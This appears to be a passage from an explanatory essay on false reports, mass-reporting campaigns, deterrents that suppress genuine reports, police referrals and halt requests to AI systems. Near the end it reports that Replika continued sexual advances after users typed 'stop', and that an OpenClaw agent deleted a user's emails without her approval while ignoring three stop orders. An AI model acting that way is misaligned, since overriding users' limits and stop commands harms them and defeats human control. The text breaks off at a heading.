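A few people can produce many of the false reports. *Cybersecurity Misinformation Detection on Social Media* (2021) examined three months of tweets warning of phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. One community of accounts produced about 51% of the false warnings, and a single user posted 650 of them. The study doesn't show that these people meant harm. An operator that found this community could deal with about half of the false warnings by checking its claims once.

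Most chatbot conversations are private, so a campaign of reports would have to target either something public, such as a shared conversation or a customised chatbot, or the chatbot itself. For example, a government's supporters might report every answer critical of it as harmful. If the company adjusted its model according to the number of complaints, a few hundred people could change what the chatbot tells everyone.

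### One case instead of 500

The simplest defence is to merge reports about the same thing. When 500 people report a post, the software opens one case that lists the senders, and a reviewer reads the post once. At six minutes each, 500 readings would take 50 hours. The software has to match reports by the item they concern, not their wording, because a language model can phrase the same accusation in 500 different ways. It should also look for new facts in each report. If 499 people call a post offensive and one adds that the writer has just left home with a gun, the reviewer needs to see that report first.

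After reports are merged, the system still has to decide how high to rank the case in the queue. Complaints from unconnected people about the same post are evidence against it. Suppose the base rate is 0.2%, as in the running example, and each independent report doubles the odds that the post breaks the rules. Ten independent reports would raise those odds from 1 to 499 to 1,024 to 499, a probability of 67%. After 500, the post would almost certainly be in violation. But if all 500 senders were following one organiser's instructions, their reports reflect only one person's opinion.

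Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because interviewing ten members of one family teaches them less than interviewing ten strangers:

$$\text{effective reports} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1) \times \rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of reports and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between them, which is 0 if the senders act independently and 1 if they all act as one.

| Correlation between 500 accounts | Effective reports |
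|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 1, the 500 accounts count as one report, and the probability that the post breaks the rules is 0.4%. The post reported by the ten strangers, with a probability of 67%, would go far ahead of it in the queue. The formula also limits how much an attacker can gain by adding accounts. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million accounts would count as no more than ten reports.

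The operator has to estimate the correlation from behaviour. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) proposes looking for coordination across whole groups, which can reveal a campaign even when each account looks normal. Researchers often count how many times two accounts did the same thing, as *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) explains. An operator could do the same with reports. If one account has reported 40 posts and another 38, with 36 in common, they have reported 42 different posts between them, and their overlap is 36 out of 42, or 86%. Two ordinary users might both report a viral post, but they would almost never share 36 obscure ones. If all 500 accounts overlapped this much and the operator used 0.86 as the correlation, together they would count as 1.2 reports.

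Honest people also act together. Fans of a singer coordinate harmlessly, according to the 2025 study, and thirty pupils who see the same threat in a class chat will all report it within the hour. Discounting the pupils' reports does little harm, because they still count as one, and one report of a threat to life is enough to get it read. The risk is greater for complaints about the chatbot's answers, where members of a patients' group who notice a wrong dose may look just like a campaign. A reviewer can settle the matter by looking up the dose, unless the discount has pushed the case so far down the queue that nobody reads it.

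### Limits on how many reports one person can send

The overlap method needs accounts with a history, so an attacker can evade it by using each account only once. Old accounts aren't necessarily honest either. Meta (2026) found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to hold until they looked established. Nothing suggests that the makers meant them for false reports, but an attacker could use accounts like these to file them.

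They would also defeat a *rate limit*, a cap on how many reports each sender can make in a given time, that applied only to accounts. At one report a day each, 575,000 accounts could send about four million a week, four times the total in the running example. A limit per device is harder to evade. If someone runs 500 accounts on 20 phones, and the operator accepts five reports a day from each phone, only 100 reports a day get through. But people in libraries and women's shelters share computers, so the operator should hold extra reports for later instead of deleting them, and exempt reports that someone is in danger from the limit.

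Rate limits can also hurt someone reporting a wave of abuse, so she needs to be able to select all the messages and send them as one report. Curl's team would like a site that supports rate limits and a minimum account age, but these would not have stopped the flood of reports to curl, because most come from people who have never sent it one before.

The remaining defence, which costs almost nothing, is to use the number of reports to decide how soon somebody reads a case, but never as sufficient grounds for hiding a post or closing an account. If 500 linked accounts report an activist's shared conversation as incitement to violence, a platform with the 50-report rule hides it within minutes. With the defences above, the limits reduce the reports to 100, the software merges them into one case with the weight of one report, and a reviewer spends six minutes reading the conversation before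 leaving it up.

The operator then has to decide what to do about the accounts. Meta's *Security* describes removing each hostile network as a whole, because removing accounts piecemeal makes it easier for the group to come back. Removing a whole network requires evidence about every account, since some members may have believed the organiser, and a ban would stop them from reporting anything else.

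### Twenty-one million tips

Companies can also flood a reporting channel. Since 1998 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation and makes them available to the police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent about 170,000, or 0.8%. Online companies sent the rest, and more than three quarters of the company reports came from five companies. NCMEC escalated over 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

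Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 total, in rounded figures:

| What the AI-related reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Material that Amazon found in its AI training data, with nothing police could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users who made, held or altered abuse images, or tried to make them | 182,000 |
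| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000 |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Other cases, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

NCMEC does not publish how many AI-related reports led, or could have led, to police action. At least 73% could not have, because they came from Amazon. The most promising for investigators are the 182,000 reports about users' own conduct, 12% of the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (November 2026) counts more than 400,000 reports, roughly the total without Amazon's, and adds that many of them do not establish what part AI played.

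Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train its models, and it reported every item that its software matched with known abuse images. People at Amazon later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports and found that only 4,376 were correct, a precision of 0.4%. The company withdrew the rest. Hash-matching is usually close to conclusive, but Amazon had accepted loose matches to avoid missing anything. Even so, if it scanned two billion items, its software wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800, a specificity above 99.9%.

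Even the accurate reports were useless. They included neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). They also gave no details of where Amazon had found the material, so NCMEC could not trace it or have it removed, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed cases. Checking every image before reporting it, at 30 seconds each, would have taken about 9,200 hours, or a year's work for fewer than five people.

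The reports also misled the public. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, none about an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, blames both Amazon, for sending so many reports with so little explanation, and NCMEC's form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for an AI-generated image, a real photograph in training data or a user's typed request. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026.

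American law encourages this kind of excess. A company that fails to report abuse it knows about can face a penalty, while the police bear most of the burden of a useless tip. In the threshold rule, the company's *C_false* is close to zero, so it reports nearly everything. At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash", and the company's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law, according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026).

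NCMEC reduces its workload by having staff label an image once and using software to recognise the copies, leaving analysts free to look at new ones. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and one child's images have appeared in NCMEC's files more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Companies can also bundle related incidents into one report. Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* lists bundling as one reason the number of reports fell in 2024, so a lower count does not necessarily mean less abuse.

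NCMEC also names the companies that send poor reports. In 2025 it listed 12 whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened, including Amazon's AI division, X.AI and Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters. NCMEC says reports from Amazon and X.AI improved significantly in the first months of 2026. Police forces that receive referrals from AI companies about planned violence could publish a similar list, with the share of each company's referrals that gave officers enough information to act.

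## Fees, bans and identity checks, and the genuine reports they suppress

NCMEC names the companies that send poor reports, which puts pressure on businesses that have the resources to do better. An operator can also put pressure on ordinary people with a *deterrent*, a burden or penalty attached to reporting, such as a fee, a ban or an identity check, that is meant to reduce false reports. Deterrents also discourage some people who have a real problem to report, and the loss of their reports is called *suppression*.

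### A shorter queue and 600 missing reports

Suppose the operator in the running example introduces a deterrent that stops 90% of false reports and 30% of genuine ones. The filter stays the same.

| Per week | No deterrent | With the deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| False reports sent | 998,000 | 99,800 |
| Genuine reports sent | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| False reports reaching reviewers | 49,900 | 4,990 |
| Genuine reports reaching reviewers | 1,800 | 1,260 |
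| Precision | 3.5% | 20% |
| Genuine cases missed | 200 | 740 |

Reviews fall from 51,700 a week to 6,250, which cuts the number of full-time reviewers needed from 129 to 16. One report in five is now genuine, so alarm fatigue should ease too. The change would look like a great success to a manager who saw only the review queue.

But missed cases rise from 200 to 740. The filter wrongly sets aside 140 of these, which an operator could recover with a better filter or by reading more of the reports it set aside. The people who would have reported the other 600 decided not to, so better triage can't recover those.

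Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a genuine report. The deterrent saves 45,450 reviews and loses 540 genuine reports that reviewers would otherwise have read:

$$\text{break-even harm} = \frac{\text{reviews saved}}{\text{genuine reports lost}} = \frac{45{,}450}{540} \approx 84 \text{ reviews}$$

At six minutes a review, the operator saves about 8.4 hours of work for each genuine report it gives up. That is a good trade for reports of rude answers but a terrible one for reports of threats to life, since even spending 474 hours to find each genuine report was arguably worthwhile.

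The result also depends on how well the deterrent separates genuine reports from false ones. If it deterred only 3% of genuine reports, the operator would save about 83 hours for each genuine report lost. If it deterred 30% of both kinds, precision would stay at 3.5% and the operator would save under three hours for each genuine report lost, the same as if it had deleted 30% of its reports at random.

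An operator could also cut the false reports that reach reviewers by 90% by raising its filter's specificity from 95% to 99.5%. If sensitivity held at 90%, reviewers would still see all 1,800 genuine reports, and users would have no new reason to stay silent. A filter that good may not exist, but an operator should check before charging users to report.

### Charging for false alarms

Seattle bills alarm companies $115 for a false burglar alarm and $230 for a false panic, duress or robbery alarm, according to the city. The charge falls to $30 if the company cancels the call before officers arrive. The company may pass the charge on to its customer. The city says that raising the fines owners paid directly had no significant effect on false alarms, locally or nationally. A company that installs thousands of systems is better placed to prevent false alarms than a shopkeeper who doesn't know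 why a sensor tripped.

The city based its fees on a study of what responses cost, which may explain why a false panic alarm costs twice as much. But the cost of responding covers only *C_false* in the threshold rule. Missing a genuine panic alarm is far worse than missing a burglary, so a city that wanted people to press the button when they were unsure would charge less for false panic alarms.

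Seattle's test for a false alarm makes the problem worse. The city charges the fee unless officers find physical evidence of a crime, attempted crime or other emergency. A shop assistant is right to press the panic button when a customer threatens her, but if he leaves before the police arrive, there may be no physical evidence. The city may waive the first fee if the owner takes a class on using the alarm, but only once in seven years for each site.

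Suppose a chat service took a $5 deposit with each report and returned it if the report proved genuine. A father who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a message to his son was dangerous would expect to lose $4.50 by reporting it. Under the threshold rule he should report it, because a 10% chance of a threat to life is far more than enough to justify reading the report. Someone who wanted to get a rival's account closed might willingly pay the $5. The deposit would therefore favor people who were confident, well off or highly motivated, and a malicious reporter may be all three.

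A free allowance makes a fee less harsh. Pittsburgh charges alarm holders only after two false alarms, and a single address there produced 81 calls, according to CBS News. An owner who gets 81 false alarms has a fault to repair, but an honest person whose third report is mistaken does not, since most reports are false even when people send them carefully.

Pittsburgh's rule would suit automated reports better. If a business built an app on a chatbot and its software reported every conversation that mentioned a knife, the AI company could allow a few false reports and charge for the rest. The business could avoid the charge by correcting its software.

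### Phones without a name or number

American mobile networks must connect 911 calls from phones that have no contract and no credit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, adopted this rule in 1996, when checking a caller's account could be slow and might involve asking for credit card details. The call centre usually can't identify these callers or ring them back, so the phones are much like a public report form that requires no account.

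In 2015 the regulator proposed to end the requirement after a six-month transition. The FCC's *911 Call-Forwarding Requirements for Non-Service-Initialized Phones* (2015) gives the share of these calls that concerned real emergencies:

| Place and period | Genuine calls |
|---|---|
| Parts of four states, late 2006 | Under 1% to 3.5% |
| Tennessee, three months in 2008 | Under 2% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2011 to 2013 | About 8% |
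| North Carolina, one month in 2008 | About 9% |
| Montgomery County, Maryland, one month in 2008 | 30% |

Call centres may have defined a genuine call differently, so the differences between places are hard to interpret. But in every place, most calls were false. In Tennessee, one child's calls in a single night nearly stopped a centre from receiving real emergency calls.

In one month, North Carolina classed 132,885 of 159,129 calls from phones without service as non-emergencies and another 11,395 as malicious. Only about 8% of the false calls were malicious. Many of the other false calls probably came from children, since parents often hand down old phones as toys. Cutting off all phones without service would have blocked the malicious calls, but also about 14,800 calls that may have been genuine.

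A few phones caused much of the trouble. California identified 266 repeat callers who made over 77,000 calls to 911 in seven and a half months, mainly from phones without service. Eight of them made more than 1,000 calls each. The FCC had already required some of these phones to show call centres a number made up of 911 and seven digits from the handset's serial number, so that a centre could recognise a phone without knowing who owned it. It had also told networks they could block a phone at a centre's request where state and local procedures allowed, but the networks declined to do so, citing technical and legal concerns.

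Supporters of the 2015 proposal argued that people no longer needed phones without service because prepaid service had become cheap. NENA, the emergency call centres' association, wanted to keep the requirement in 2008 but had changed its mind by 2013. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks To Refresh the Record* (2013) reports NENA's claim that most charities and domestic violence advocates had stopped handing out these phones.

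The National Network to End Domestic Violence disagreed. In its survey, 83% of organisations that help victims still gave out such phones, and 45% of those believed that their clients used them for emergency calls, as Toone reports in *911 community, others provide input in FCC proceeding on non-service-initialized (NSI) devices*. An abuser may smash a victim's phone, stop paying the bill or install spyware, but the victim can hide one or more spare phones without paying for a contract. The survey casts doubt on NENA's claim, but it recorded what organisations believed and did not count calls, so it can't show how many emergencies the proposal would have affected.

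The mobile industry's trade group, CTIA, added that a phone with a paid contract can briefly look like one without a contract when it is just coming out of a tunnel, or when the only signal comes from another network. An identity check can therefore exclude people who have identification but can't show it when they need help.

Tennessee's call centres found 188 valid emergencies among just over 10,000 of these calls. If dispatchers spent two minutes on each false call, they would spend under two hours on them for each genuine emergency. Many people would accept that, although false calls also occupy lines that other callers need.

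The proposal has not taken effect. In August 2026, federal regulations (eCFR, *911 Service*) still required networks to pass on all wireless 911 calls without checking the caller's account. The FCC's September draft notice, *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (2026), also lists carrying these calls among providers' duties.

A chat service can copy the serial-number idea by giving a random code to each browser that opens its public form. If one browser sends 40 invented threats, reviewers can block that browser without learning anyone's name. A determined person can get around the block by clearing the browser's data, but a child playing with the form probably won't. An abused woman can still report without identifying herself.

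### Suspending the sender

To deter abusive reporting, Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend the processing of notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must first give a warning, limit the suspension to a reasonable period and assess each case individually, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*. Under the Act's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is baseless without any real analysis. Platforms must also consider the sender's intention where they can identify it.

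These conditions protect honest people. Someone who reports 40 holiday photographs as terrorism meets them, but someone who reports 40 ambiguous threats and is wrong about all of them does not. A rule that only counted failed reports would catch nearly everyone who reports often, because long runs of failures are normal for honest reporters.

Suspension still has a serious weakness, because the platform also stops processing the sender's genuine notices. The man who reported the photographs may see a real threat the following week. An operator can allow for this by still reading any report in which he says someone is in danger. Suspension is also easiest to evade for people who don't mind losing an account, as curl's team found.

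OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) warns that misuse of the complaints process, such as "submitting manifestly unfounded notices", may result in action. It doesn't say what the action would be, whether a warning would come first, or how OpenAI would treat an honest mistake. A user who needs ChatGPT for her job might decide not to risk sending a report she's unsure about.

Cantina, a social app with AI characters, has a better rule. It prohibits knowingly false reports, organised campaigns and reports meant to harass or silence someone, and it may suspend offenders' ability to report. It also promises never to penalise people who report in good faith just because their reports lead to no action, and encourages users to report when they are unsure.

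Parts of Cantina's rule could still apply to people who need help. It treats repeated reports about the same content as abuse once reviewers have made a decision, even if the decision was wrong. It also tells users not to use reports to resolve personal disagreements. A woman whose former partner is using an AI character to humiliate her is in a personal dispute, and she may have to report the character twice before a reviewer understands why it is cruel.

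### When a call for help can cost someone her home

The best evidence of suppression comes from American nuisance property ordinances. These local laws let a city penalise a landlord when police respond to a property too often, for example three times in six months. Landlords often react by evicting the tenant or telling her not to call 911.

Matthew Desmond and Nicol Valdez examined every citation issued under Milwaukee's nuisance ordinance in 2008 and 2009. *Nuisance Ordinances and Domestic Violence* (Kroeger and La Mattina, 2024) reports that about a third followed 911 calls by women who were victims of domestic violence, and that more than 80% of the landlords who received such a citation evicted the tenant or threatened to.

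*Silenced* (Golestani, 2022) measures how many victims stopped calling, using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The survey therefore includes crimes that police records omit. Golestani compared 40 metropolitan areas before and after cities adopted these ordinances, using data from 1979 to 2004. Assault victims became 13% less likely to report a crime in their own home, and renters were particularly affected. Reporting of crimes with no connection to a property did not change, and neither did the number of victims, so the ordinances seem to have suppressed reports without reducing crime.

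Golestani also found about 12% fewer domestic violence calls to police in California after cities adopted such ordinances. In the running example, a 13% loss would be 260 genuine reports a week, less than half the 600 assumed earlier. But Golestani's average includes homeowners and people who had never heard of the ordinance, so renters who knew the risk probably held back more often.

The evidence on deaths conflicts. Golestani found that homicides by partners increased, mainly among male victims. Kroeger and La Mattina studied 167 Ohio cities from 2000 to 2016, during which 44 ordinances took effect, and found that such homicides fell. They argue that Golestani's data mostly cover laws against noise and parties, whereas theirs cover laws aimed at crime. They suggest that Ohio's laws may have deterred abusers or ended dangerous relationships. Reports of non-fatal partner violence also fell,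 and Kroeger and La Mattina can't rule out that victims were reporting less of it, so the Ohio laws may have suppressed reports even if they saved lives.

Some cities have tried to protect victims. Chicago amended its ordinance to exclude calls made to prevent domestic or sexual violence. But an exemption works only if someone records the call correctly. In one case Golestani describes, a neighbour reported that a man was beating a woman in a flat, and the police logged it as "boy/girl trouble". The landlord then received a notice that the tenant was disturbing her neighbours. In another city, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, helped a woman named Markham fight an ordinance that had put her at risk of eviction, and the city repealed it.

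An AI company could make the same mistake if it penalised somebody with power over the person reporting. Suppose it withdrew a school's access after pupils sent too many unconfirmed reports. The head teacher would have a good reason to tell pupils to stop reporting, and the company would see only that the school's false reports had fallen.

### Fear of what happens next

People may also stay silent because they fear the response. After the press reported that white police officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed black man, in Milwaukee in 2004, the city received thousands fewer 911 calls, according to the American Sociological Association's *Police Violence Against Unarmed Black Men*. Marquette Law School's *Calling 911 in the Wake of Police Violence* (2016) cautions that some of the missing calls may have been duplicate reports of the same crime. Michael Zoorob challenged the finding in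 2020, and the original researchers defended it. The finding is therefore weak evidence for how much fear of the police reduces reporting.

People in a mental health crisis may also fear being taken to hospital against their will. In 2020 the psychologists Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber published a study of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they feared unwanted practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation. Many said they would be more honest if therapists explained clearly what would lead to hospitalisation. The study included only clients who had hidden such thoughts, so it doesn't show how common this is.

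This suggests that before users ask for help, a chat service should let them find out in a few sentences who will read the request and whether anyone might send the police. OpenAI's Trusted Contact does some of this by warning the user before it notifies anyone.

### Whether police referrals silence users

OpenAI and Anthropic tell the police about some users who appear to threaten others. No published study appears to have measured whether this makes users less open. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter and has more than a billion weekly users, so the risk to any one person is tiny. But people who read about an arrest don't usually calculate the odds, and those who have had bad experiences with the police may be especially wary.

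The argument for privacy is that people need somewhere to express frightening thoughts, and most people who have such thoughts will never act on them. A man who writes that he wants to kill his brother may calm down during the conversation or take the chatbot's advice to call a helpline. If he expects the police to come, he may write nothing, and then neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can help. A mistaken referral to the police can also do great harm, particularly to someone with a psychotic illness who panics when armed officers arrive.

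The public safety case is that the brother never agreed to take this risk. He can't protect himself from a plan he doesn't know about, and a company that knows may be the only one able to warn him. After Tumbler Ridge, few people would accept a rule that reviewers must never call the police. If referrals scare a would-be killer away from the chatbot, he also loses its help with his plan.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 1,000 users a year tell a chatbot about a real plan to hurt someone. Without referrals to the police, the conversation leads 5% of them to give up the plan, which prevents 50 attacks. With referrals, the police could stop the 100 clearest cases, but a fifth of the users no longer disclose their plans. Of the 800 who still do, the police stop 80, and 5% of the other 720 give up, so 116 attacks are prevented. In this example, referrals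 prevent more attacks unless they silence about two thirds or more of these users.

If the conversations instead led 20% to abandon their plans, they would prevent 200 attacks without any referrals, and referrals would prevent more only if they silenced fewer than about 29%. Which approach prevents more attacks therefore depends on how often a chatbot changes someone's mind and how many people referrals silence, and nobody has measured either. The calculation also leaves out the harm of mistaken referrals and the loss to harmless users who stop confiding.

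Research on therapists gives some support to the privacy case. After a California court decision in 1976, many American states required therapists to warn people whom a patient had threatened. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that these mandates increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have disclosed less, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed violent. Only the first explanation would apply to a chatbot, since it is available to everyone.

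The evidence supports keeping police referrals rare and explaining them clearly. Self-harm cases need to be handled separately, because the user is the one in danger and an honest conversation may be the best protection.

People who report somebody else need a further assurance. A girl who sees a threat in a friend's chat may hesitate to report it because her own conversations mention drugs. The company could promise that whoever reviews her report won't search her account for minor rule violations.

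### Penalties for staying silent

Governments may try to solve the opposite problem by punishing companies that fail to report. Banks have faced such penalties for decades if they don't tell the authorities about transfers that look like money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains how large fines for failing to report can make the reports useless.

In Takáts's model, a bank checks a transfer and receives a signal that it is either suspicious or ordinary. The signal is sometimes wrong. The government can't see the signal, only whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transfer was money laundering, but it never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer. With small fines, the bank doesn't bother to check. With moderate fines, it checks and reports the suspicious transfers. With very large fines, it reports the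 ordinary ones too. This last change happens when

$$F > \frac{c}{\beta_0 \times I_0}$$

where *F* is the fine, *c* is the cost of filing a report, *β₀* is the chance that an ordinary-looking transfer is in fact money laundering, and *I₀* is the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer.

Suppose 1% of transfers are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. An ordinary-looking transfer then has a 0.11% chance of being money laundering. If a report costs $50 to file and the government uncovers the truth about 5% of unreported transfers, the bank will report everything once the fine for failing to report money laundering exceeds about $890,000. The share of reports that involve money laundering then falls from 8.3%, when the bank reports only suspicious transfers, to 1%, and the government cannot tell from the reports which transfers the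 bank found suspicious.

In the model, when money laundering becomes more harmful, the government investigates more and is more likely to catch a case the bank did not report. The bank's expected penalty therefore rises even if the fine stays the same. To prevent useless reports, the fine should fall, though politicians usually raise it after a disaster.

Takáts found that American data fitted the theory. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But useless reports may not have caused the decline, since prosecutors may have had other priorities.

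Later studies of Italian banks had mixed results. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded that bankers probably reported too much between 2009 and 2012, although they also seem to have missed fewer real cases. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Inspections produced better reports than Takáts's model predicts for large fines, perhaps because an inspector can look at how a bank makes its decisions, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome.

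In October 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN (2025), and US banking regulators also issued guidance to help banks concentrate on the reports most valuable to the police. The guidance was meant to cut unnecessary filings, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*.

AI companies could face the same incentives. If a law fined them heavily for every attack by a user they hadn't reported, their safest choice would be to refer everyone their filters flagged. In the running example, the police would receive 51,700 reports a week, 49,900 of them false. Amazon's million useless tips to NCMEC came from a similar imbalance.

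Takáts suggests charging banks a small fee for each report and returning the money to the industry, so that each bank has a reason to be selective. Such a fee is far less dangerous than one on a frightened user, because a large company can afford it and has staff to judge the evidence. But a company might also withhold a doubtful report about a real threat to save money. For threats to life, regular inspections of how reviewers make decisions seem safer than heavy fines or fees.

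### Telling lies from mistakes

North Carolina's figures suggest that deterring malicious reports would do little to reduce reviewers' workload. Suppose that 8% of false reports in the running example were malicious, and that a perfect deterrent stopped all of these and no others. Reviewers would still receive about 45,900 false reports a week, and precision would rise only from 3.5% to 3.8%. A deterrent that removed 90% of false reports would therefore have to stop mostly people who had pressed the button by accident or made an honest mistake. A confirmation page can prevent accidental reports without threatening anyone.

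Penalties for lying are still worthwhile, because they protect the people whom liars accuse. The other deterrents are much less precise:

| Deterrent | Who it tends to stop | Whom it hurts most | Where it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a false report | People who are unsure or short of money | Poorer users and children | Businesses that send many reports automatically |
| Identity check | Hoaxers, and people who need to hide | Abuse victims and people afraid of the authorities | Requests that need a signature, such as removal of an intimate image |
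| Penalty after a set number of failures | Anyone who reports often | People who face repeated danger | Faulty software |
| Suspension for proven lies | Liars who value their accounts | Honest people, if reviewers mistake an unproven report for a lie | Any channel, with an exception for reports of danger |

A chat service is often better able than the police to prove that a report is false, because it can compare a screenshot with its own records. Before it penalises a student for submitting a fake, it should check whether he made the image himself, since another pupil may have sent it to him.

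Honest users also need to know that they can report safely, so the report form could say, "You won't be penalised for an honest mistake." To keep that promise, the company could forbid reviewers to penalise anyone for a report unless they record which statement was false and how they know the sender knew it was false.

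## Requests to stop the system

A company often has to respond to a halt request before anyone can check the facts. Seattle's police can wait for a camera to confirm a burglar alarm, but a user whose AI agent is deleting the wrong files will lose more of them while she looks for proof. However, a company can't let one user shut down its chatbot for a billion others. The amount of proof it asks for should depend on who would be harmed if the request were a mistake.

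### Who pays for a false halt

| Who pays | Example | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking | A user stops her agent halfway through a purchase | Stop at once and ask for no reason |
| An organisation | An office worker stops the agent that sends a firm's invoices | Hold the invoices and call the person in charge |
| Outsiders who depend on the agent | A stranger asks a clinic to stop the agent that books its patients' transport | Stop the agent from contacting the stranger, and check before stopping the rest |
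| All users | A father asks a company to switch off a chatbot character | Stop it for his child, and halt it more widely only on evidence |

A user who stops her own agent by accident loses a few seconds, so under the threshold rule the operator should obey such requests even if nearly all of them are accidents. The operator also doesn't need to check whether a stop request is true, as it might with a report, because the request is an instruction. The user may have seen a fault or just changed her mind, and since the agent works for her, she doesn't have to explain. A stop button should stop the agent first and then offer a way to resume, unlike a report form, which asks the user to confirm before it sends anything.

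Shared accounts make stop requests harder to handle. Suppose a husband presses Stop on an account he shares with his wife while her agent is filing her tax return an hour before the deadline. His mistake could cost her a late fee, and the company probably can't tell which of them pressed the button. The company should still stop the agent, because otherwise a frightened user would have to prove who she was while the agent kept working. But it should save the agent's work, notify both spouses and let either one restart the agent.

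A halt can also leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is switching a user's car insurance, and she presses Stop after it has cancelled the old policy but before it has bought the new one. She is now uninsured. The agent should still stop, even if it judges that buying the new policy is necessary, since she may have pressed Stop because it was buying the wrong one. The screen should then list what the agent has done and offer to finish or reverse the switch.

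Designers can avoid much of this problem by ordering the steps better, such as buying the new policy before cancelling the old one. A few steps are dangerous to interrupt, such as a software update to a medical device. Designers can mark these in advance, and the screen can show how many seconds remain. The agent must not be able to mark its own steps this way, or a faulty agent could make itself impossible to stop.

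### When users typed "stop"

People often use a chatbot by typing, so many will type their halt requests too. Two cases suggest that this can fail badly.

Some users of Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner, reported that it continued its sexual advances after they typed "stop", voted down its messages or chose a "brother" setting. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of Replika from Google's app store, written between 2017 and 2023. They used software to select the negative ones and a language model to find complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, then removed 240 that the model had chosen wrongly, which left 800. Of these, 177 (22.1%) described unwanted sexual behaviour that persisted, often after the user had objected, and 85 (10.6%) described safeguards that failed.

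These percentages are shares of the harassment complaints, not of Replika's users. The 800 reviews were about 0.5% of those collected, people with a grievance may be more likely to write a review, and the researchers couldn't see the conversations. The study therefore shows that many users had this experience but not how common it was. The chatbot also ran on much older models than today's. Complaints fell significantly in 2023, after Italy's data protection authority acted against the company and the company restricted the chatbot's sexual features.

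The second case concerns OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and can message from their phones. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked hers to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), her real inbox was much bigger, so the software shortened the conversation to fit what the model could read at once, and the instruction to wait was lost. Her screenshots, which Willison describes, show that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, while it kept running commands to delete her emails. She had to run to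 the computer to end it.

Yue's explanation covers why the agent started deleting, but not why her orders to stop failed. OpenClaw already had a stop command that did not depend on the model, but it worked only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words, such as "stop" or "abort", according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. She typed "STOP OPENCLAW", so the software probably passed it to the model as ordinary conversation. Commenters told her that a plain "stop" would have worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*.

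The developers soon added more phrases, including all three of Yue's orders and stop words in other languages, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). But the whole message still has to match a phrase on the list, so "stop, you're deleting everything" would not work. Software that runs a user's own agent can be much less strict. It could pause whenever a short message contains the word "stop" and ask whether the user meant it. Someone who writes "stop at the chemist on the way" would lose a few seconds. GoClaw's *Panic Stop* describes another agent program that checks each message for its stop phrase before doing anything else and, if it finds the phrase, cancels everything it is running for that user.

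### Do agents obey?

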